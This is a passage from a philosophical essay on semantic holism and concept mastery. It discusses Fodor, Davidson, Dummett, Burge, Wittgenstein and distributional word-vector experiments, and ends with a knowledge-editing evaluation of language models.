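Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in their book *Holism* (1992), prefer to reject premise 1. They argue that if we count some inferences as part of a word's meaning, we won't find a place to stop, so we should count none. On their view, "cat" means cat because of a causal relation between the word and cats, and it would still mean that even if its user inferred nothing from "That's a cat".

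A theory of this kind has to explain how anyone can use a word wrongly. Suppose that cows cause a farmer to say "cow", but so does a horse at dusk. The theory must explain why the word means cow and not cow-or-horse-at-dusk, since if it had the second meaning, he would not have made a mistake. Atomists have proposed several answers. One is that only the causes that operate in good conditions count, and another is that only those that operated while he was learning the word count. Fodor proposed that horses cause the farmer to say "cow" only because cows do, while cows would go on causing it even if horses didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds none of these answers convincing, and reports the objection that the atomist will have to mention the speaker's other beliefs to separate errors from correct uses. The farmer's mistake is a mistake partly because he would take it back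 if he heard the animal neigh, and he would do so because of his beliefs about cows and horses.

Other atomists trace a word's meaning to the occasion when somebody first used it to name something. But a name can come to refer to something else. "Madagascar" seems to have been a name for part of the African mainland before travellers misapplied it to the island. Pointing is also ambiguous, as in Wittgenstein's example of the pencil, because the first person to point and say "cat" was pointing at an animal, a mammal and a tabby.

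No object or event is an unless, so nothing could cause people to say "unless" in the way that cats cause them to say "cat". An atomist can adopt a separate theory for words such as "unless", "of" and "quickly", but atomism then covers only part of the language. It is hard to imagine how someone could master "unless" without having anything to put on either side of it. The word is therefore good evidence for the minimum claim but poor evidence for the total claim, since it matters very little what the two sides are about.

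Fodor and Lepore also argue that meanings can't be bundles of inferences, because we then couldn't build the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its parts. We can understand "pet fish" the first time we hear it by combining what we know of "pet" and "fish". But people infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, and they don't infer this about pets or fish in general. Block replies that "weighs less than three ounces if it is a fish" can itself be one of the inferences that belong to "pet". This is consistent, and a holist who counts every inference as part of meaning has no reason to exclude it. But it is very implausible as an account of mastery, since a child can follow "My aunt has a pet fish" with no idea what the fish weighs. The example is therefore evidence against the total claim about speakers, whether or not it also undermines holism about meaning.

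### What Davidson's conditional covers

In *Truth and Meaning*, Davidson states his holism as a conditional. If sentences get their meaning from their structure, and words are only abstractions from sentences, then nobody can give the meaning of one word without giving the meanings of all the rest. He does not argue at length for the second condition, that words are only abstractions from sentences. An atomist would deny it, as would anyone who thinks a good sample of sentences is enough to settle what a word contributes to their meaning.

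The conclusion is about what it takes to *give* a meaning, which is the job of a theory. Davidson wants a finite set of axioms from which we can derive, for each sentence of a language, a statement of the conditions under which it is true. For "Snow is white", the axioms should yield that it is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson considers a rival theory on which "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green. This statement is correct, since both sides are true. But it would have to follow from axioms that also give correct results for every other sentence containing "snow", "white", "grass" or "green", and it is hard to see how it could. For example, an axiom that interprets "snow" in terms of grass will give the wrong result for "That is snow" when the speaker is pointing at snow.

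A linguist who tests such a theory may therefore need to look at sentences from all over the language, but it doesn't follow that a speaker needs them. Davidson begins his paper with the observation, which he accepts with some reserve, that we can learn a language because a finite vocabulary and a finite set of rules prepare us to understand endlessly many sentences. If a language has only ten names, ten verbs and the word "and", someone who knows these twenty-one words and how to join them understands a hundred simple sentences and any number of longer ones. So understanding "every sentence in the language" may require surprisingly little if the language is small. It requires a great deal if the language is English, but Davidson's argument doesn't show that a speaker who has mastered "red" must have mastered English.

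Gaifman finds a limitation in Davidson's approach. A system of axioms shows the connections between parts of a language well enough, but it is bad at showing where one part does not depend on another, because axioms create connections nearly everywhere. We therefore can't use a theory of this form to find out whether "red" depends on "money".

### Dummett's fragments

Dummett compared the holist's picture of language to dominoes, where a player can't know the significance of a single piece without knowing the rules of the whole game. On his own view, molecularism, as Gaifman presents it from *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991), a person must know some fragment of the language to understand a sentence. Within a fragment, small sets of words depend on one another. Dummett's examples are the most general colour words, the pair "male" and "female", and the trio "father of", "mother of"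 and "child of". Between fragments, the dependence runs one way. A person must understand "fragile" before she can understand "I am afraid that I forgot that it was fragile", but not the reverse. And to understand what a vindictive person is, she must know what it is to act vindictively.

The best examples of one-way dependence come from mathematics. Gaifman argues that people can understand the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) without understanding the real numbers, which include the square root of 2, but can't understand the reals without the natural numbers. Fermat's last theorem says that no natural numbers other than zero satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand this claim, but only top experts can follow Andrew Wiles's proof. The proof uses concepts that did not exist in Fermat's time, so if the total claim were true, Fermat would not have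 understood his own theorem.

Dummett's main objection to holism is that it makes a first language unlearnable. If a child had to master the whole language before any part of it, she could never begin. Holists can reply that she has mastered a whole language at every stage, first a small one of fifty words and later a larger one that replaces it. But then "dog" changes its meaning every time she learns a new word, which leads to the instability objection.

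A better reply is that people sometimes learn concepts in a batch. Block gives the example of "force", "mass", "kinetic energy" and "momentum", which can't be defined in terms the student already understands. Students learn them together, along with ways of solving problems. So someone can go from having none of a group of concepts to having all of them without acquiring them one by one. But this group has only four concepts, and the students already have a language in which a teacher can correct them.

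Dummett's objection succeeds against the total claim even if mastery comes in degrees. The holist can weaken the claim to say that any mastery of one concept requires at least a little mastery of every other. This avoids the objection as stated, because a child could then learn all the concepts together, gradually. But a two-year-old who asks for more juice has no mastery at all of the concept of a mortgage. The objection doesn't count against the claim that mastering one concept requires mastery of a moderately sized group of concepts.

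Dummett's account is weaker on where his fragments end. Gaifman asks whether "human" depends on "animal", and whether "red" depends on knowing that colours are a different kind of thing from sounds and tastes. He says such questions stop having answers if we press them a little. He proposes instead that a person understands a word if she has an adequate piece of the network around it. How much is adequate varies with our interests, as the legal standard for a driving licence varies from state to state. Gaifman calls this a holist's answer, but his holist does not expect any single speaker to master the whole network, so Gaifman too rejects the total claim about mastery.

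Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that Dummett's position turns into full holism. On Dummett's account, to understand a word we must understand a range of representative sentences that contain it. Those sentences contain other words, which we can understand only through further sentences, and Havlík thinks this continues until every part of the language is linked to the rest. He first concludes that the fragment of language we need to understand may have to be the whole language. By the end of the paper, he concludes that holism "cannot be escaped". He thinks holism suits language models because they learn how each expression relates to a vast number of others, and in his view meaning needs no other grounding.

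The cautious version is hard to deny, because we don't fully know which concepts require which others. The strong version doesn't follow, because it requires Havlík's chains of concepts never to close, and they can close after a few steps. Gaifman observes that, on Dummett's principles, a fragment built from "this is", "that is", "red", "blue", "green" and "brown" would be enough for understanding those expressions. A learner can do without "The table over there is red", which brings in "table", if she has enough sentences like "This is red". Here too, she needs enough sentences of a certain type, but no particular sentence.

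Dummett says that a fragment "could in principle constitute an entire language", meaning that it could be all the language some people had, as Wittgenstein imagined of the builders. Havlík quotes this statement and seems to take it as support for the idea that each fragment may grow until it includes everything, but it counts against that idea.

Havlík's own proposal also leaves room for closed groups. He defines a minimal corpus as a body of language that we can add expressions to without changing the grounding of those already in it. If some such corpus is smaller than the whole language, its expressions don't depend on the rest. Whether small ones exist is partly an empirical question. A language model uses the same adjustable numbers for everything, so training on texts about mortgages may slightly alter how it handles "red". That is part of how the model learned to use "red", and doesn't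 show that using "red" requires mastering "mortgage". Havlík offers the minimal corpus as a theoretical description, not a way to measure anything, so he doesn't tell us how large one would be.

### A sore thigh and a beating tomorrow

Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years. He knows that his wrists and fingers are arthritic, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that having arthritis is better than having liver cancer. He tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

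It is natural to say that the man falsely believed he had arthritis in his thigh. If so, he had the concept of arthritis without the link to joints that appears in the dictionary definition. If the concept required that link, he must have been worried about some other condition that he called "arthritis", and the doctor changed the subject instead of correcting him. Neither of them would describe the conversation that way.

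Burge then imagines a community in which doctors and everyone else also use "arthritis" for this kind of trouble in the thigh. A man there with the same bodily history who said the same words would be right about his thigh, but he would have a different concept. So which concept a person has depends partly on how the people around him use words, and he can rely on them for much of what he doesn't know. But if someone applied the word "orangutan" to a fruit drink, Burge says, we should be reluctant to say that he believed he had been drinking orangutans for breakfast. His mistake is too large, and we conclude that he has attached the wrong word to an ordinary concept of juice.

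The man with arthritis fits an account on which mastery comes in degrees. He has the concept, since he can think of his wrists as arthritic, and he has mastered much of its range, though he lacks a rheumatologist's knowledge. If mastering one concept required mastering the whole language, he would have mastered no concepts, and neither would his doctor, who presumably has gaps elsewhere in the language.

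In section 650 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein observes that we say a dog is afraid his master will beat him, but not that he is afraid his master will beat him tomorrow. If the dog cowers when his master picks up the stick, that is enough for us to say he fears a beating. But it is hard to think of anything the dog could do today that would show fear of a beating tomorrow, rather than general nervousness or fear of a beating now. A child can show this fear by asking how many nights are left, or by planning to be at her grandmother's when the day comes. Having the concept of tomorrow requires some way of keeping track of days, and a life in which it matters which day is which.

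In another remark, which opens what older editions print as the second part of the book, Wittgenstein says that we can imagine an animal angry, frightened or happy, and asks why we can't imagine it hopeful. He answers that only those who have mastered the use of a language can hope, because hope belongs to a complicated form of life, his term for the shared ways of acting and responding within which a language has its use. This may be too strict. A dog that waits by the door at six every evening looks fairly hopeful, and some people would say that it is. But it can't hope that its master will get the job, or keep hoping that he is alive despite evidence that he is dead, and cases like these make up much of what we mean by "hope".

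Wittgenstein is asking what a creature needs to fear or to hope, not what it needs to master the word "hope". But a speaker can hardly have mastered "hope" if he can't tell what sort of creature could hope for what, so the demands on the speaker will be at least as great. To master "hope", he needs some grasp of the future, of wanting, and of not being sure. For "red", he needs some other colours and a rough idea of good light. For "unless", he needs two statements to join, and almost any two will do. These demands differ in kind as well as in number, so a single figure for how much of a language a concept requires would be meaningless.

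What we should require of a speaker also depends on what she is doing. Gaifman imagines that Jill knows Terry is a man and wants to find out whether he is married. Someone tells her that he is a bachelor, and she correctly concludes that he is unmarried. It doesn't matter that she has never realised the word applies only to men, though it would matter very much if she were writing a dictionary. So when a person or a language model goes wrong with one word, we should doubt its grasp of another only to the extent that the two are linked. Someone who can't use "sell" correctly probably doesn't understand "buy" either, but may understand "red" perfectly well.

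## Whether meanings can be shared if all words are interdependent

Nobody has to master all of English to master "buy". A holist about meaning can accept this and still hold that what a person means by "buy" depends on everything else in her language. But then it is hard to see how two people could mean the same thing by it. Suppose that what a person means by a word depends on all the beliefs she would express with it. Anna believes that it is wiser to buy a house than to rent one, and Ben believes that it isn't. Since their beliefs about buying differ, they mean different things by "buy", and when Ben says "It isn't wiser to buy", he only seems to be denying what Anna said. The instability objection, as philosophers call it, is that under holism any change of belief changes every meaning, so no two speakers share one.

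### What the objection threatens

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other things that holism seems to rule out. If Anna comes to agree with Ben, she has not strictly changed her mind, because there is no single claim that she used to accept and now rejects. She also cannot validly draw a new conclusion from what she already believes, because accepting it gives her a new belief, and her words then no longer mean what they meant in the premises. A child changes the meanings of all her old words whenever she learns a new one, which was the problem with the holist's reply to Dummett. And Ben can fully understand what Anna tells him only if he already shares all her beliefs, in which case he learns nothing new from her.

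Psychologists would lose their generalisations too. We expect thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them to try to drink the water. But if no two people share any belief, no two people believe there is a glass of water in front of them.

A holist could say that we never really communicate or disagree. But someone who learns that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo has surely not changed what she means by "elephant", and we should be more confident of that than of any theory of meaning that implies she has.

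Margolis and Laurence (1998), in *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, describe how a change in one belief would spread to distant words if all words are interdependent. A boy called Larry acquires a new belief about feathers, which changes what he means by "feather". He thinks of birds as feathered flying animals, so "bird" changes as well. He believes that birds are animals, so "animal" changes, then "human", and then "mommy". Margolis and Laurence are responding to Eric Lormand, who had suggested that a word has many meanings at once, so two people can share some of them. Larry and his brother Moe might both think of a bird as a thing that mommy calls "a bird", even if Moe, who is perhaps blind, associates nothing else with the word. Margolis and Laurence reply that this meaning also changes when "mommy" does.

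That is a good reply to Lormand, given full holism. But the chain leaves out how large each change is. Larry's new belief might alter "feather" a good deal, "bird" a little and "mommy" by an amount nobody could detect. Whether that helps the holist depends on whether such changes can be measured and whether nearly identical meanings are good enough.

### Nearly the same

Many holists say that similar meanings are good enough. Anna and Ben mean nearly the same thing by "cat" because they share most of their beliefs about cats. This answer works less well for a name like "Omaha". Somebody who grew up in the city has thousands of beliefs about it, while somebody who has never been there may have only two or three.

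Fodor and Lepore object that a holist cannot use shared beliefs to explain similarity of meaning. Anna and Ben can both believe that cats are mammals and that cats are smaller than dogs only if they mean the same by "mammal" and "dog", and a holist denies that they do. The explanation therefore relies on sameness of meaning, which the holist cannot assume.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, also doubt that similarity of meaning would be useful even if we had it. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. A man in a coma on his deathbed is in a state quite similar to death, but he is alive, so a theory that assigns "dead" only a meaning similar to its usual one may give the sentence the wrong truth value. Similarity also isn't transitive. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats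 are not much like explosions. Anything is similar to anything else in some respect, so a holist has to specify which respect matters.

One way to keep truth fixed is to divide a word's meaning into a wide meaning, which is roughly what the word refers to, and a narrow meaning, which is its role in a person's thinking. Only the narrow meaning is holistic. If Anna says that pork chops are generally better in Memphis than in Portland and Ben denies it, their narrow meanings differ, but the same facts about pork chops would make Anna right and Ben wrong. This view also helps with similarity, since two people can share a belief in the sense that the same facts would make it true. But the wide meaning, which isn't holistic, makes the disagreement possible. The two meanings may also vary independently. Fodor and Lepore ask why a word couldn't have the narrow meaning of "water" and refer to the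 number four.

Akeel Bilgrami appeals to context instead. People have very different beliefs about sugar, but few of them matter when someone offers you sugar with your coffee. The ones that do are about how sugar looks and tastes, and you probably agree on those. So the two of you can mean exactly the same thing by "sugar" in this conversation, even though your beliefs about it differ overall. This is plausible in the coffee case, but less so when people disagree about the belief that matters, as when Anna and Ben argue about whether sugar causes diabetes. Bilgrami proposes to leave the disputed belief out of the shared meaning, but that belief may explain why Ben refuses the sugar.

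A holist can also say that the community fixes the meaning. Anna and Ben then mean the same by "arthritis" because they belong to a group that accepts certain inferences about arthritis, whichever of these they accept themselves. This fits Burge's patient, who deferred to his doctor. But it isn't clear whether the group's inferences are those of the majority or the experts, and experts change some of their beliefs every day. If the change spreads the way Larry's did, today's speakers share a language with one another but not with yesterday's speakers.

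Brandom's version relies on the inferences people *should* make, which change less than the ones they do make. On this view, chemists who didn't know gold's atomic number should still have drawn the same conclusions about gold as we do. But even these inferences can change if every inference that preserves truth counts toward a word's meaning. If gold is cheaper than platinum, we should infer "worth less than platinum" from "gold", and that inference would become wrong if gold's price rose to match platinum's. Nobody thinks this would make older remarks about gold unintelligible.

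These replies work better together. Context narrows the range of beliefs on which two speakers have to be similar, and wide meaning gives a sense in which they share those beliefs. But a holist who relies on similarity without wide meaning still needs a way to compare two people's words that doesn't assume they already share some meanings.

### Counting the company a word keeps

Computational linguists have a measure of similarity in meaning that they designed for other purposes. It is based on the distributional hypothesis that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings across a large body of text. People usually quote the linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" But Musil (2020) points out in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* that Firth considered a word's company only one of several levels of its meaning.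 Musil prefers Zellig Harris's more careful statement that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution. A correlation allows us to use distribution to measure meaning without equating the two, just as a doctor can use the height of a column of mercury to measure a fever.

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, use this hypothesis to answer the instability objection. They start with a made-up table showing how often each word on the left occurs near each word at the top.

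| | paws | bark | wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| cat | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a word vector, which represents a word by its relations to other words. We can also treat the numbers as coordinates, so that each word is a point in a space with three dimensions. A common measure of how similar two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

```
                     a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃
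cos(a, b) = ───────────────────────────────────
            √(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²)
```

For "dog" and "cat", the numerator is 50 × 48 + 77 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 2,714. The two square roots are about 91.9 and 48.2, so the cosine is about 0.61. For "cat" and "bird", the numerator is 134 and the cosine is about 0.06. "Dog" and "bird" have a cosine of about 0.21, mainly because both occur near "bark". A cosine of 1 would mean that two words occur near the three others in the same proportions. If "cat" became twice as common and all its numbers doubled, its cosines would stay the same.

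The choice of columns matters a great deal in such a small table. If we delete the column for "paws", the cosine of "cat" and "bird" rises from 0.06 to 0.62. Fodor and Lepore had raised a similar objection to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who wanted to identify concepts with positions in a space. A space for comparing faces may predict which faces people find alike if one of its dimensions is the width of the nose, but it won't if we replace that dimension with the weight of the face's owner. They asked what entitles anyone to choose one set of dimensions over another, and thought this was a restatement of the old problem of which beliefs belong to a concept.

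Grindrod and colleagues reply that nobody has to decide which properties are basic in a distributional model, because its dimensions aren't properties like blueness or height. A simple model has a column for every word in the vocabulary, and the numbers are just counts. Engineers often compress these columns into fewer dimensions, but they can choose how many to keep by testing how well the model performs. This seems a fair answer, although some of the tests are about whether two sentences are similar in meaning, so engineers rely partly on people's judgements of similarity when they choose how to measure it.

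### Positions and neighbours

Suppose Anna and Ben have the same beliefs about Nebraska, except that Anna thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and Ben has never heard of Guadalajara. In Fodor and Lepore's terms, Anna's space has a dimension that Ben's lacks. A cosine compares two points in one space, so we can't use it to compare her "Nebraska" with his.

Most people who work with word vectors avoid this problem by comparing a word's neighbours instead of its position. Two maps of Britain may give London different coordinates because they use different grids, but London is nearer to Brighton than to Leeds on both. If we rotate all the vectors in a space, the words' coordinates may change, but the cosines between them stay the same. Grindrod and colleagues call this view of meaning differential. To compare "know" in two spaces, we list the words with the highest cosines to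 "know" in each and see whether the lists match. This works even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

Historians of language already rely on neighbours in this way. "Awful" once meant roughly "awe-inspiring" and now means "very bad". William Hamilton and colleagues built spaces from texts of different periods and tested their method by checking whether the neighbours of "awful" had changed accordingly.

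The method also partly answers the objection that similarity presupposes shared meanings. When "understand" is on both lists, it counts as the same neighbour because it is the same written word, and nobody has to show first that it means the same in both texts. The holist can therefore compare meanings without assuming that any two are identical. But spelling is sometimes a poor substitute for meaning. If we compared the French word "pain", which means bread, with the English "bread", we would find "beurre" on one list and "butter" on the other, and conclude that the words have nothing in common. To do better we would need to match the two vocabularies, and Fodor and Lepore could then ask how we knew which words to match.

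### Adding Hemingway to Stein

If every word depends on its relations to others, adding text may change every neighbour of every word. Grindrod and colleagues tested this with Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only 5,317 different ones. For each word, they counted the other words that occurred within ten places on either side. They then added Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has under 1,500 words, and counted again.

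All nine of the nearest neighbours of "glass" changed. In Stein's novel they include "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade". After the addition, the nearest are "saucer", "waiter" and "table". Hemingway's story is set in a café, and he uses "glass" for something to drink from. "Know" kept the same nine nearest neighbours in the same order: "understand", "it", "see", "think", "feel", "like", "I", "love" and "say". Their cosines with "know" changed only slightly. The one for "understand" went from 0.9523 to 0.9528.

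The counts explain most of this. Stein uses "glass" twice, so at most forty words of surrounding text determined its vector, and Hemingway's five uses added up to a hundred more. She uses "know" 1,405 times, which gives about 28,000 words of surrounding text, and Hemingway's three uses added at most sixty, which were very unlikely to make much difference. The instability objection still relies largely on the idea that if everything is connected, a change anywhere will upset everything. The holist can fairly reply that everything in this model is connected, yet what happened to "glass" had almost no effect on "know".

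The second experiment used far more text and a different kind of model, word2vec. This is a small neural network that learns to predict a missing word from the words around it. A word's vector consists of the strengths of its connections to the network's middle layer. Grindrod and colleagues trained one model on 372,194 Wikipedia articles, containing about 143 million words, and another on the same articles plus the entire Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added about 21 million words.

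"Can" has the same ten nearest neighbours in both models, starting with "could", "must" and "will", and only the last two change places. The list for "atomism", which occurs nine times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia, changes more. It loses "structuralist", "hegelian" and "dialectics" and gains "common-sense", "stoics" and "metaphysics", but the other seven words stay, and "hermeneutics", the theory of interpretation, is at the top both times. The list is fairly stable but not very good, since anyone who knows what atomism is would expect something about parts or atoms before hermeneutics. The model seems to have captured little more than that "atomism" is a scholarly word from philosophy, so a word's neighbours can stay the same even when they reveal little about its meaning.

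(Musil would not call this kind of word2vec model holistic. He thinks that a network which predicts a word from its surroundings treats single words as the basic units, and that the reverse arrangement, which predicts the surroundings from a word, suits holism better. But in either case each word's vector comes from training on its occurrences with many others, which is all the interdependence that the experiment needs.)

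We should be careful about drawing conclusions from either experiment. The paper gives before-and-after lists for four words, chosen as examples, which is too few to show how stable a whole vocabulary is. Word2vec also starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text produce different vectors and may produce different neighbours. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the change in "atomism" comes from the encyclopedia and how much from chance. The paper mentions this randomness and cites work by Maria Antoniak and David Mimno which suggests that larger bodies of text give more stable results.

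Both experiments also compare a text with the same text plus additions. This is reasonably similar to comparing one person before and after she reads a book, so it bears on learning and change of mind. It is less similar to comparing Anna with Ben, since they have heard and read mostly different sentences. A closer test would train two models on texts with no sentences in common and check whether "buy" had the same neighbours in both.

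Finally, these small models give each word a single vector, so "glass" gets the same numbers in "a glass of wine" and "a glass door". In current language models, a word's vector changes with the sentence. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that this doesn't affect the case for holism, since the vectors still lie closer together when the words are more similar in meaning. That may be right about how such models represent words, but the argument doesn't show how stable the neighbours of "know" are in a current model.

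### What kind of holism survives

All the cosines of "know" changed, so its meaning changed very slightly if meaning consists in a word's exact relations to other words. But its neighbours stayed the same, so its meaning did not change if meaning depends only on which words those are.

On the second description, the model is no longer an example of full holism, because a list of neighbours can stay the same through many small changes in the model. Grindrod and colleagues can still call their view holistic, because they define holism as the view that relations among all or many of the expressions in a language determine what they mean. By the stricter definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they would have avoided instability by giving up holism. That seems sensible, since the part they would be giving up has little to recommend it.

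They sometimes prefer the first description, though. They sympathise with the philosopher Mary Hesse, who thought that each new use of a word shifts the meaning of every other word, "however little", and they see this sensitivity as an advantage because it can reveal slow changes we would otherwise miss. They then have to explain how people understand each other through similar meanings rather than identical ones, and say how similar those meanings must be.

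They offer two answers. The first is that communication succeeds by degrees, and we speak of failure only when we notice a difference. Suppose you ask whether I like peas, I say yes, and you serve marrowfat peas, which I don't like. We understood "peas" slightly differently all along, but the difference didn't matter until you served them. The second answer is that there may be a threshold for successful communication, which we could find by observing when people complain that they have misunderstood each other.

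Both answers are reasonable, but neither gives a numerical threshold for how much difference in meaning we can tolerate, and a single threshold probably wouldn't work. In the Wikipedia model, "must" and "can" have a cosine of 0.89, yet someone who heard "You can leave" as "You must leave" would have misunderstood badly. Someone who is vague about the difference between a pea and a marrowfat pea can usually still talk about dinner without trouble. The difference we can tolerate depends on what we are using the words to do, and we can't read that from the vectors.

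The experiments therefore support a limited reply to the instability objection. A system can represent each word by its relations to the others and still represent most words in much the same way after it takes in new text. This doesn't show that the representations are meanings. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge that a word's meaning may explain how it is used, rather than the reverse. Perhaps people use "dog" near "bark" because of what "dog" means, and the vector only records the result. Many critics would add that a vector has no contact with dogs. The experiments also don't show that a system with these vectors understands the words. A printed table can contain the vector for "dog", but nobody would say that the table understands "dog". If a language model does understand the word, that must be at least partly because of what the model can do with the numbers.

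## Beliefs learned as a system, and what happens when one is changed

People use words to say what they believe. If Anna says the shop is shut, she probably also believes she can't buy milk there, and if she finds it's open, she will change her mind about the milk. Wittgenstein thought our beliefs are connected like this from the moment we have any. If he was right, we can look for beliefs in a language model by changing one and seeing what else changes.

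### A whole system of propositions

Wittgenstein wrote the notes in *On Certainty* (1969; new edition 2025) in the last eighteen months of his life and never revised them. Many are about G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher who claimed to know for certain that he had two hands and that the earth had existed for many years before his birth. Wittgenstein didn't doubt these things, but he thought "know" was the wrong word for them and wondered how we come to be so sure of them.

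Wittgenstein gives part of his answer in sections 140 to 144. He says we don't learn to make judgements about the world by learning rules. Adults teach us particular judgements along with their connections to other judgements, until a whole body of them seems plausible to us. So when we first believe anything, we believe a whole system of propositions rather than a single one. He adds that "light dawns gradually over the whole". His example is a child who hears that someone climbed a certain mountain many years ago. She doesn't ask whether the mountain was there at the time, and nobody tells her that it was. She accepts that along with the story. As she learns more, some of her beliefs come to stand fast while others stay easier to shift. He thinks the ones that stand fast do so because of what lies around them, not because they are obvious in themselves.

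In section 105 of *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein says that we test a hypothesis only within a system we already accept. In section 225, he says that he holds on to a nest of propositions rather than a single one. In section 410, he says that our knowledge forms an enormous system, and that a piece of it has the value we give it only within that system.

Three claims are easy to confuse here. The *learning claim* is that we acquire beliefs together, not one at a time. The *support claim* is that our beliefs are reasons for one another. The *content claim* is that a belief about mountains, for example, is about mountains only because of its place among the believer's other beliefs.

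Beliefs may be learned together, support one another, or get their content from one another, and none of these implies the others. A child may learn a nursery rhyme and the days of the week on the same afternoon, though neither supports the other. A detective may collect clues from different witnesses over several months and find that they strongly support one another. He understood what each witness said before he had heard the rest, so this mutual support doesn't show that any of the clues got its content from the others.

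Sections 140, 141 and 143 are mostly about learning, and sections 105, 142, 144 and 225 are mostly about support. Section 410 is ambiguous because the "value" of a piece of knowledge could be its meaning or its worth as evidence. It states the content claim only on the first reading.

The remark about the light is also puzzling, because if the child starts with a whole system, nothing seems left to dawn gradually. Perhaps Wittgenstein is thinking of a room at daybreak, where we see everything dimly at first and then more clearly. The child who hears about the mountain has only vague ideas of the past, distance and other people's lives, and these become clearer together. This reading fits the view that mastery comes in degrees.

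What stands fast may also not be a belief in the ordinary sense. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, trace *On Certainty* back to an idea in Wittgenstein's early work, that sense has limits or foundations which are themselves nonsensical. On that reading, "The mountain existed at the time" shows in what the child does, rather than being one more item she has stored. For example, she asks how the climber got down but never whether there was anything to climb. In section 144, Wittgenstein says that learning to believe things is learning to act accordingly. So to find out whether a model believes something, we should look at how it does tasks in which the matter comes up, as well as at what it answers when asked.

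### A dog, a tree and a dead president

Davidson argued for the content claim more directly. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he says that we identify a belief by its place in a pattern of other beliefs. His example is the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool bodies that circle a hot star. If someone believed none of this, Davidson asks, can we be certain he was thinking about the earth? Most people will say yes, since the man walked on the earth and grew his food in it, but this would be less certain if he also had no beliefs about ground, distance or places.

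"Rational Animals" (1982) has a better example, which Davidson took from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog misses this and barks up the oak. It seems natural to say the dog believes the cat went up the oak, but Davidson asks what makes this a belief about a tree. Someone who believes something is a tree usually also believes that it grows, needs water, has leaves or needles and would burn. Davidson says there is no fixed list of such beliefs, but unless the dog has many of them, we have no reason to say its belief is about a tree rather than about a tall thing or a thing that smells of cat.

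This argument is convincing about "tree", but it doesn't show that the dog believes nothing. The dog would stop barking if it saw the cat on the lawn, so it seems to have got something wrong about where the cat is, even if our word "tree" implies too much to describe its mistake. Davidson did conclude that animals without language have no beliefs, but he needed a further argument that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief. He also moves between what a creature believes and what would justify an observer in attributing that belief to it. He thought the two couldn't differ much. Someone who disagrees can still accept his point as one about evidence.

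In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983), a chapter of his book on folk psychology, the philosopher Stephen Stich describes a woman who could still say a sentence after losing the beliefs connected to it. Mrs T had been shocked in her youth by the murder of President McKinley, and in old age she gradually lost her memory. When someone asked what had happened to McKinley, she still answered that he had been assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, or what an assassination was, and she no longer knew what death is. Most people who hear the story say she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

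Stich used such cases to argue against theories that define a belief as a state with certain causes and effects inside the head, whatever else the person believes. He thought that how we describe a belief depends partly on the person's other beliefs. Mrs T's state may still have produced the same words as when she was thirty, but the old description no longer fits it.

The story seems to support the content claim, but Mrs T has lost a great deal. Suppose she first forgot who succeeded McKinley, then which city he was shot in, and then who shot him. At each stage we would still say she believed he was assassinated, though she could say less and less about it. Losing these connections would weaken the belief without ending it. The connection to death matters much more than the connection to a city, and once she loses it, there is little left to call a belief. Her belief could have faded gradually,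 without ending on any particular day.

Stich's later account of how we describe beliefs fits this reply. In *Reply to Egan*, he sums it up by saying that our descriptions of what people believe are vague, depend on context, and are influenced by how similar the other person's outlook is to our own. A doctor testing Mrs T's memory might record that she still remembers McKinley's assassination, but a grandson who wants to talk with her about how the president died would soon find that she doesn't. Because similarity influences these descriptions, we should be careful when applying them to a language model, which may share nearly all our sentences but resemble us very little in other ways.

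### Changing one fact

The support claim and the content claim both suggest a test. We change one thing a model holds true, then check whether the model changes what should change with it and keeps the rest. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a large-scale test of this kind in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. In one example, they give the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe, and then check six things.

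| What they check | Right result after the change |
|---|---|
| What follows logically | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling |
| Facts about the new brother | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to Prince | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Another name for Prince | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new brother |
| Other answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
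| Unrelated facts about Prince | His mother is the same as before |

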